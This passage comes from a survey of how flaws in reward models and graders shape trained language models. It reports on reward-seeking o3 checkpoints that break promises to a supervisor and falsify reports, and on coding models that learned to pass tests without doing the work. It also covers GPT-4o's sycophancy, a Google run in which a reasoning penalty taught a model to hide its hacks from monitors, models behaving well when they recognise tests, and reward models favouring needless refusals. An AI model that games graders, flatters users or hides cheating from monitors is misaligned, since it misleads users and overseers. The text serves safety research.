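Here $f$ is the style, $G_f$ means the grader prefers it, and $D_{\neg f}$ means the other party prefers the opposite. If one copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the other in 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. The parties' disagreement matters because a model told only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

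The team tested the measure on three models it had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader, which the team attributes to weak training of that model.

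They then applied the measure to four checkpoints (saved stages) of a reinforcement-learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the first checkpoint to the last, though the growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. The gaps between other pairs of parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to documents about authority.

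Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

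In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. In a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports, the gap was also small early in training and large late in training.

These comparisons give good evidence that beliefs about a grader affected the late checkpoint's honesty, since the two copies differed only in the documents they had learned from. They are weaker evidence about what made the checkpoint sensitive to those beliefs, because the study covers a single o3 training run, with no second run under a better grader. The documents described an automatic code grader, so this part of the study does not show that a flawed reward model makes a policy reward-seeking.

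Experiments with two other models come closer to testing the effect of a flawed grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks rewarded by automatic tests, and both had learned to pass the tests without doing the intended work. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for the trained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. The synthetic documents concerned code style and never mentioned the shortcuts, so the models had learned something broader than the shortcuts themselves.

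Again, the graders were tests, not reward models. The comparison is also between models before and after training, with no matched models trained on tests that could not be gamed. Some of the increase could therefore come from reinforcement learning on code in general, and the o3 results suggest that such training can widen the gap even when no one deliberately encourages hacking.

Reward-seeking would limit how much a better reward model could achieve. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, points out that even a perfect grader could train a model that behaves badly where no one is grading. A reward-model benchmark tests the grader but can't show why the policy satisfies it. A reward-seeking model may also recognize safety tests of the finished policy and give the answers it expects to score well. HarmBench and similar tests would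 then overstate how safely it behaves elsewhere.

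## Failures reported by AI developers

Most of the training experiments used small models, and in the clearest of them the researchers introduced the flaw themselves. AI companies have also traced faults in their own, much larger models to the rewards used in training. These reports cover products that people actually used, but they are weaker evidence about causes, because a company usually changes several things at once and seldom trains a second model without the suspected reward error. Companies also choose which failures to publish, so the reports show that a major developer's checks can miss reward errors, but not how often this happens.

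### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fullest account. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

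The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI counts this as a safety concern because it could affect mental health, emotional dependence and risky behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a milder example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. When a user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

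OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models in much the same way as InstructGPT, but with a reward that combines many signals. These signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answers, and how well the answers follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. These votes are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

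An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without any single signal getting worse. Suppose the total reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{votes}},$$

where $w$ is the weight on votes. A balanced answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on votes, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on votes | Reward for the balanced answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
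|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The order reverses at a weight of about 36%. If two teams each proposed adding 20 points of weight to signals like these, either change would be harmless alone, but both together would train the model to flatter. The primary reward model's benchmark accuracy would not change, because it ranks the two answers correctly throughout.

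The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI says that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. It calls its explanation an early assessment, and its account doesn't include the weights or a training run without the votes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This supports OpenAI's account, but it also comes from OpenAI staff.

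The new signal can't fully explain the sycophancy, because the version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version dated from late March, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from a few days before the full account, describes votes as a regular part of how the company shapes its models, so votes may have influenced earlier versions as well.

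The New York Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was live for only a few days, so these cases are weak evidence of its effects, but they show why a chatbot that agrees too readily is a safety concern.

### Why the checks did not stop the launch

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on candidate models.

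| Check | What it covered | Outcome for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Hands-on use by experts | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
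| Trial with a small group of users | Votes, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's deployment tests tracked sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the company had not yet made this work part of its launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that OpenAI was already working on tests for sycophancy, and that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

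The user trial was a poor check for flattery because it partly relied on thumbs-up votes, which were also part of the reward used to train the update. A model that had learned to win votes through flattery would do better in the trial as the problem got worse. Return visits have the same weakness if people come back for the flattery. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the trial were more likely to return daily to this version than to the others.

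Accounts differ on how clearly the experts had identified the problem. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, people who talked to the model noticed something that the metrics did not show. OpenAI launched the model based on the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

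OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said that problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality would be grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. Other promised changes included more weight for hands-on testing and a trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback. In its earlier statement, OpenAI had said that it would revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

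These changes mostly concern tests of the finished model. A test of the reward could have come earlier, but it would have needed to cover all the reward signals combined. OpenAI had tested the training changes individually, and each had looked beneficial. Benchmarking each reward model separately would also have missed their combined effect, because the policy learned from the weighted total.

One suitable test would use pairs of equally clear and detailed answers, one correcting a user's mistake and the other endorsing it. The developer would score both with the complete reward, using the old weights and the new ones. If the endorsing answer scored higher in 10% of the pairs before a change and 40% after it, the developer would have a warning before training began. Some prompts should include stored memories, since those may have contributed to the fault. Outside researchers can't run this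 test on a commercial model unless the company shares its reward signals and their weights.

The test would also detect sycophancy only if someone had thought to include it. RewardBench, for example, has sets for chat, safety and reasoning but none for sycophancy, although audits of reward models show that sycophancy can be measured.

### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

An accurate grader can cause harm if developers apply it to the wrong text. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that during a training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. Developers read this reasoning, or have other models read it, to check whether a model is cheating.

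Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

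A developer who counted only the terms would have seen a large improvement while the solutions were getting worse. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80.

Unlike the GPT-4o incident, this case has a comparison run. In a similar run without visibility of the model's thoughts, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because the comparison Google describes covers what the model wrote, not how often it took shortcuts, and reward hacking can also grow during ordinary training.

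No reward-model benchmark would have detected this error. The penalty could have identified every shortcut correctly and still taught the model to stop mentioning them. But a simple check of the training software could have exposed the fault before the run. The developer would take one final answer $y$ and attach two different pieces of reasoning, $c_1$ and $c_2$, only one of which mentions a shortcut. If the reward is supposed to ignore the reasoning, then

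$$R(x, c_1, y) = R(x, c_2, y)$$

should hold for every prompt $x$. Any consistent difference would show that the grader can see text it shouldn't. During training, developers could also compare how often the solutions contain shortcuts with how often the reasoning mentions them.

### OpenAI's goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) provides the best-documented link between a learned habit and a particular reward. OpenAI's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures, a mostly harmless quirk. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger one.

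The first clue came from a feature that let users choose ChatGPT's personality. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

OpenAI then compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

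Comparing responses to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks attract both goblins and high scores, but it doesn't prove that the words themselves earned the extra reward. Responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A stricter test would replace the goblin with a plainer metaphor, leave everything else unchanged and score both versions. The distinction matters less for training, because a feature that often appears in high-scoring responses can spread, as in the experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues with planted rewards for particular words.

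OpenAI concludes that the habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had that prompt, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI suggests that reusing the model's own outputs helped the habit spread. Fine-tuning a model on responses shaped by earlier training reinforces the quirks in those responses. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, as well as excessive mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

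OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex, its coding tool. The old reward, the reused data or both could explain the increase, because OpenAI doesn't separate their effects.

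Ordinary accuracy tests are badly suited to this kind of error. An answer with a goblin metaphor may be just as good as one without, so the pair would not fit a benchmark that needs a better and a worse response. OpenAI's comparison could have revealed the preference before the habit spread, because it needs only sampled responses and their scores. In this case, a safety researcher had come across a few of the creatures and asked colleagues to include them in an early check. A developer could instead run the comparison for every common word and look for those that raise the score across many datasets. With thousands of words, some would stand out by chance, so the developer would have to repeat the test on new responses.

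A preference for goblins is easy to see and does little damage. A reward that slightly favoured unjustified certainty could spread that habit in the same way, but a search for single words might not find it.

### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI discovered its sycophancy and goblin problems largely because users and employees noticed them. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which describes a method that aims to find such unexpected problems before release, without a separate test for each one. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next response. Automated graders then look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common the known kinds will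 be.

The method tests the policy rather than the reward, so it finds a fault only after training has produced it. But it covers the effects of the whole mixture of rewards, and models are less likely to recognize it as a test, which matters if some of them behave well mainly when they expect to be graded. The researchers checked this by asking GPT-5.2, in separate calls, to tell tests from real use. It classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100% of conventional evaluations.

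Williams and colleagues tested the method on a fault in GPT-5.1. The model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They call this a new form of reward hacking, but their study is about detection and does not trace the behaviour to a particular reward. They found that replaying conversations would have revealed the fault before release, although they tested this in hindsight and on only one fairly common fault. OpenAI later included a test for the behaviour in the system card for GPT-5.4, its published report on that model's safety.

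Forecasts of how often a known fault will occur were less dependable. The method correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 types of prohibited content whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before were right for 7 of the 13. But across all 20 categories of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the method's forecasts were no better overall than assuming nothing would change. It predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator trick per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, which they consider fixable. Very rare faults are a harder problem, because one that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million.

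None of the 20 categories is specifically about sycophancy. The closest is emotional reliance. The method predicted that its rate would fall slightly, from 12.6 cases per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 10.6, but the rate after GPT-5.4's release was 32.1.

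## Audits of finished reward models

An audit tests a reward model directly, so unlike replaying conversations with a finished policy, it can find faults before any policy trains on the model. The auditor collects pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature, such as length or flattery, and checks whether that feature changes the score. This needs no training run, and anyone who can download a reward model can do it.

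An audit can show that a reward model has a fault, but not that the fault will affect a policy trained with it. The reward model may overrate a kind of response that the policy almost never writes, in which case the fault would not harm the policy during a short training run.

### Length and formatting

When a benchmark pairs a strong language model's answer with a weak one's, a reward model can score well by recognizing the stronger model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) removed this shortcut by using GPT-4o to write nearly all the responses, both right and wrong. Most of the wrong ones contain a subtle error. In one example, a sentence says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement rather than superposition. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct sentence 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics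 to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts: 129 for chat, 228 for code, 529 for maths and 441 for safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong response, and each response comes in three versions: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and the same detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, at three levels of difficulty.

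| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, and most did far worse on the hard comparisons. A reward model that judged only content would score about the same at all three levels of difficulty.

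| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average but did worse than random guessing on the hard comparisons, with an accuracy of 28.4% for maths and 30.7% for code. SOLAR, a DPO-trained chat model, showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that it favours short or plain answers.

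Part of the drop on hard comparisons may reflect a reasonable preference for detail. The short chat answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the detailed ones about 350 to 490, so some users might prefer a detailed answer with one error to a correct single sentence. That preference would not be reasonable for maths and code, where a wrong answer is of little use however well it is presented. The chat pairs at the normal level are also not perfectly matched in length, as the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the right ones.

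Besides being influenced by style, reward models can struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, which should keep length from affecting its judgement of content, but its correctness scores for right and wrong answers in maths and code largely overlapped. It often failed to detect the error, and a reward model that can't detect an error has little basis for its score except presentation.

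Newer reward models do better on the hard comparisons. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested eight open reward models on them but weighted the results by the number of prompts, whereas the official method, described in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), gives chat, code, maths and safety equal weight. Under the official method, the best of the eight, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, scores about 65%, compared with 46.6% for the leader in 2024. Its accuracy is lowest in chat (55%) and code (52%), where it is still close to guessing.

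In the safety tests, when a request was harmful, the eight models scored the refusal above a longer or more heavily formatted harmful answer 89 to 98% of the time. When a request only sounded alarming, they scored the helpful answer above a longer or more heavily formatted refusal 45 to 86% of the time. A policy trained on the weaker reward models might therefore learn to refuse harmless requests at length. Neither study trained a policy to test this, although Liu, Yao and colleagues compared their scores with four existing policies trained through PPO.

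### Rewording

A reward model should also rank two answers the same way after a harmless change of wording. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench pairs. Some were natural, such as paraphrases and typos. Others were mechanical, such as adding spaces around punctuation or shortening variable names in code. A few were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the faulty one.

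All ten reward models in the study were less accurate on the changed pairs, sometimes falling below 50%. Of the seven scalar models, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. Wu and colleagues can't guarantee that every automatic paraphrase kept the original meaning, but the mechanical changes also caused large drops in accuracy.

The clearest result comes from RewardBench's maths pairs, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong solution puts it under the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so some of the apparent skill at maths was a preference for boxed answers.

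Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. They minimized the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the human rating of response $y$, $\tilde{y}$ is a paraphrase of it, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of consistency. They used $\alpha = 10$. If a response with a rating of 0.7 scores 0.8 and its paraphrase scores 0.6, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.4, so most of the pressure is towards closing the gap between the two scores. The table compares this model with one trained on the same ratings without the second term.

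| RewardBench set | Standard model: original → reworded | Consistent model: original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The consistent model was trained only on paraphrases, but it also handled other kinds of change better. The exception was safety, where it was slightly less accurate than the standard model on reworded pairs, perhaps because the training data had no examples specifically about safety.

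Wu and colleagues then used both reward models for best-of-64 sampling and fine-tuned a language model on the winning responses. An LLM judge favoured the consistent reward model's results in every setting, in up to 59% of comparisons. Yet that reward model had lower accuracy on all four original RewardBench sets, so a developer who chose by RewardBench score would have picked the worse one. The study compared only one pair of reward models, and the judge assessed general quality, so the results don't show that the fine-tuned model became safer.

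### Sycophancy and missing caveats

Researchers had found sycophancy in reward models well before the GPT-4o incident. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported that both people and reward models sometimes preferred convincing answers that agreed with the user over correct ones.

*HARVE*, by Liu, Bo and colleagues, introduced a newer benchmark, RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of answers covering 13 kinds of flaw. In total, 419 pairs come from RewardBench's Chat Hard set, and the other 784 use new questions about law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and the sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each sound answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flawed answers are on average only 1% longer than the sound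 ones, so a preference for length can't explain most of the errors.

On the 967 test pairs, the eight reward models averaged between 68% and 84% accuracy. For each flaw in the new questions, the table shows how often they scored the sound answer higher.

| Flaw | Lowest model | Average of eight | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up sources | 34% | 77% | 98% |
| Heavier legal jargon | 61% | 78% | 87% |
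| Extra citations that give no support | 46% | 71% | 96% |
| Part of a legal test left out | 46% | 62% | 79% |
| Burden of proof reversed | 87% | 97% | 100% |
| Reasoning bent towards the user's wishes | 51% | 84% | 99% |
| Disclaimers in place of an answer | 64% | 87% | 99% |
| Proper caveats removed | 21% | 60% | 77% |

Each flaw has only 62 to 70 test pairs, so the figure for a single model could be off by about 12 percentage points. The differences between models are much larger. On sycophantic reasoning, InternLM2-reward-1.8B was no better than guessing, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was almost always right. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, had a lower overall average than one with 3 billion.

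Accuracy was lowest on pairs testing for missing caveats, in which the flawed answer drops words such as "likely" or "in most cases" and states its conclusion as certain. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the properly qualified answer higher in only 21% of these pairs, a failure not visible in its overall average of 74%. A policy trained with this reward model might learn to present uncertain legal advice as settled.

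The same reward model was right 99% of the time when the flawed answer offered disclaimers instead of advice. The four models that did best on needless disclaimers were also the four that did worst on missing caveats. Eight models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that some reward models give lower scores to cautious wording whether or not the caution is justified. An audit that tested only for needless disclaimers would have ranked highest the reward models most likely to encourage false confidence. RewardBench avoids a similar problem by testing both warranted and unwarranted refusals.

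### Removing a fault by editing the score

Liu, Bo and colleagues also propose a repair, called HARVE, that needs no further training. A scalar reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, $h$, and calculates the score as a weighted sum, $r = w^\top h$. HARVE changes only the weights, $w$.

It starts with pairs where the reward model wrongly gave the flawed answer a higher score. For each kind of flaw, it subtracts the sound answer's $h$ from the flawed answer's and averages the differences, which gives a direction associated with the flaw. It then reduces the part of $w$ that points along these directions:

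$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Here $P$ picks out the part of $w$ that lies along the flaw directions, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Suppose $h$ has two numbers, the weights are 3 and 2, and the flaw affects only the second number. An edit with $\alpha = 1$ leaves weights of 3 and 0, so the flaw no longer affects the score.

For each reward model, the team targeted the three or four professional flaws it had handled worst, using at most 20 training pairs per flaw. Accuracy on those flaws rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the test pairs, 13.7 points more than with the better of two fine-tuning methods. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons also rose for seven of the eight models, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the team considered RM-Bench results when choosing $\alpha$. There were also side effects, such as a drop in GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy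 on hard maths comparisons from 36% to 29%.

The chosen values of $\alpha$ ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. Any value above 1 reverses the preference instead of just removing it. In the two-number case, $\alpha = 1.5$ would change the second weight from 2 to −1. An edited model could therefore begin to penalize justified confidence. To check for this, a developer would need pairs where the plain statement is right and the added hedge is wrong. The team didn't train a policy on the edited reward models, so it is also unknown whether a policy would find new ways to exploit them.

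*One Bias After Another* (2026) takes a related approach to simpler biases. It uses questions with known answers to test five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. It then cancels the internal features linked to a bias and uses RewardBench 2 to check the effect on general performance.

### Values inherited from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences never show up as errors because neither of the answers being compared is wrong. Researchers can find these preferences by asking an open question and scoring every token in the model's vocabulary as a complete answer. Sorting the scores reveals the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, so researchers don't have to guess them in advance.

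*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier search of this kind. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, starting from different language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Among one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favored variations of "Freedom".

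The newer study, published in January 2026, tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of such questions. To measure values, it used word lists that psychologists had compiled for agency (words about personal achievement, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. This pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

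The same leanings were present in the language models before anyone turned them into reward models. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two families assign to each one-token answer, using the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ is the probability under Gemma and $q$ the probability under Llama. The first factor keeps very rare tokens from dominating. A token that rises from 10% to 50% scores 0.48, while one that rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores about 0.000003, although its probability has grown far more in relative terms. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

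These comparisons alone can't rule out differences in how developers trained the models. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap in values narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then persisted. With a different dataset, the Llama and Gemma models became close after about 100,000 pairs, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. This is strong evidence that the base model affects what a reward model favours, since it was the main difference between the runs.

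The practical effect is less certain, because one-word answers are a narrow test and the study trained no policies. If a policy and its reward model share a base model, the KL penalty and the reward could both favour the inherited values, but the study didn't measure this. It also isn't clear that a preference for freedom over love is a fault. The result matters more for preferences that developers would want to know about, and a benchmark that only counts right and wrong answers can't reveal them.

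Political leanings are one such preference. Christian and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues that observed political bias in reward models but did not establish its source. The base model is now a plausible source, though the word lists cover general moral values, not party politics.

### Letting the reward model find its own errors

Scoring every token works only for very short answers, and the other audits find only faults that someone thought to look for. REFORM, a method presented at ACL 2026, uses the reward model to search for its own errors in longer text. As a language model writes a response, the reward model's scores guide the language model's choice of words towards text that the reward model misjudges. Developers then add these responses to the training data with the correct labels.

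Guided writing is closer to what happens in training, but it searches differently. A policy learns from its own samples over many updates, so each method may find errors that the other misses. Someone also has to judge which high-scoring responses are bad, because the reward model's score can't be used to identify them.

### How the choice of pairs can change the answer

An audit's result can depend on where the responses come from, even when the auditors know which fault they are looking for. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues found this in October 2026 when they tested a reward model from Tulu 3, an open training project.

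One paper examined what language models do when they summarize a document whose claims conflict with their training. A faithful summary reports what the document says, and may add a separate note that the claim is false. Some models instead change the claim without saying so. When one document said that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose, GPT-4o's summary said that the study had refuted this, so a reader would think the document said the opposite of what it did.

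To see whether the reward encouraged this, the team first used fixed templates to write one faithful and one unfaithful response for each of 940 documents. The responses came in two formats, summaries and answers to questions. The templates kept length, tone and fluency the same, so the faithful and unfaithful responses differed mainly in how they treated the claim.

| Type of claim | Faithful response scored higher | Average score advantage |
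|---|---|---|
| Politics, history and open scientific questions | 97.4% | +3.23 |
| Hard maths | 95.7% | +2.11 |
| Direct social bias | 93.9% | +1.07 |
| Scientific misinformation | 68.3% | +0.60 |
| Health and safety misinformation | 50.0% | +0.10 |
| False statements of fact | 23.1% | −1.06 |

The reward model usually favoured faithful responses, but the margin was about a quarter as large for the safety-related claims as a group as it was for matters of opinion. For plainly false statements, it favoured the unfaithful response. Ordinary preference data may explain this, because raters have good reason to reject false statements and few examples show the difference between making a claim and reporting one.

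The second test used responses that language models had written, and the advantage disappeared. On safety-related claims, the faithful responses scored 0.07 lower on average, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Zahraei and colleagues explain that real unfaithful responses are often fluent, well-organized corrections, which earn points for their quality. They treat the template result as the main one because the templates control for such differences, and they don't claim that the reward model favours unfaithful responses on safety topics.

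The template pairs are better for isolating the cause, but the natural pairs are probably more informative about training, because a policy learns from its own responses. The team also scored responses from successive stages of DPO training and found a pattern that an audit using only templates would have missed. For the language model OLMo-3 7B, the faithful responses to safety-related documents scored lower at all eight stages, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For Tulu 3 8B, they scored lower at all ten stages, although the difference was statistically significant at only four.

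The study also trained policies, but not against this reward model. In one experiment, the team repeated Tulu 3's DPO stage with 1,119 new preference pairs in which the faithful summary was always the better response. After the new training, the gap in faithfulness between documents the model agreed with and documents it disagreed with was 10.7 percentage points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO model. This suggests that better preference pairs can help, but the evidence is limited. The gap was only 6.3 points before any DPO, measured with a slightly different prompt, so the new pairs may have widened it less than the old ones did, rather than narrowing it. A shorter or narrower training run could also explain some of the difference, and the team didn't test whether the retrained model was still as safe in other ways.

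## Do benchmark scores predict how the trained model performs?

A benchmark helps a developer choose a reward model only if models that score higher on it also produce better results when used. Researchers can test this by scoring a set of reward models on a benchmark, using each one to select answers or train a policy, and measuring the outcome. Wen and colleagues did this in simulation and measured success with a second reward model. Other studies have mostly measured it with human votes, tasks with known answers or LLM judges.

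Testing whether benchmark scores predict the trained model's performance normally requires a separate training run for each reward model, so most studies cover fewer than 20 reward models, and a single unusual one can change the result. Best-of-n sampling doesn't require these runs, so it allows much larger comparisons.

### RewardBench 2 and best-of-n sampling

Malik and colleagues ran the largest comparison, using RewardBench 2, their successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

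| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that a model should decline |
| Maths | 183 | They reach the wrong result |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but several other answers are right |

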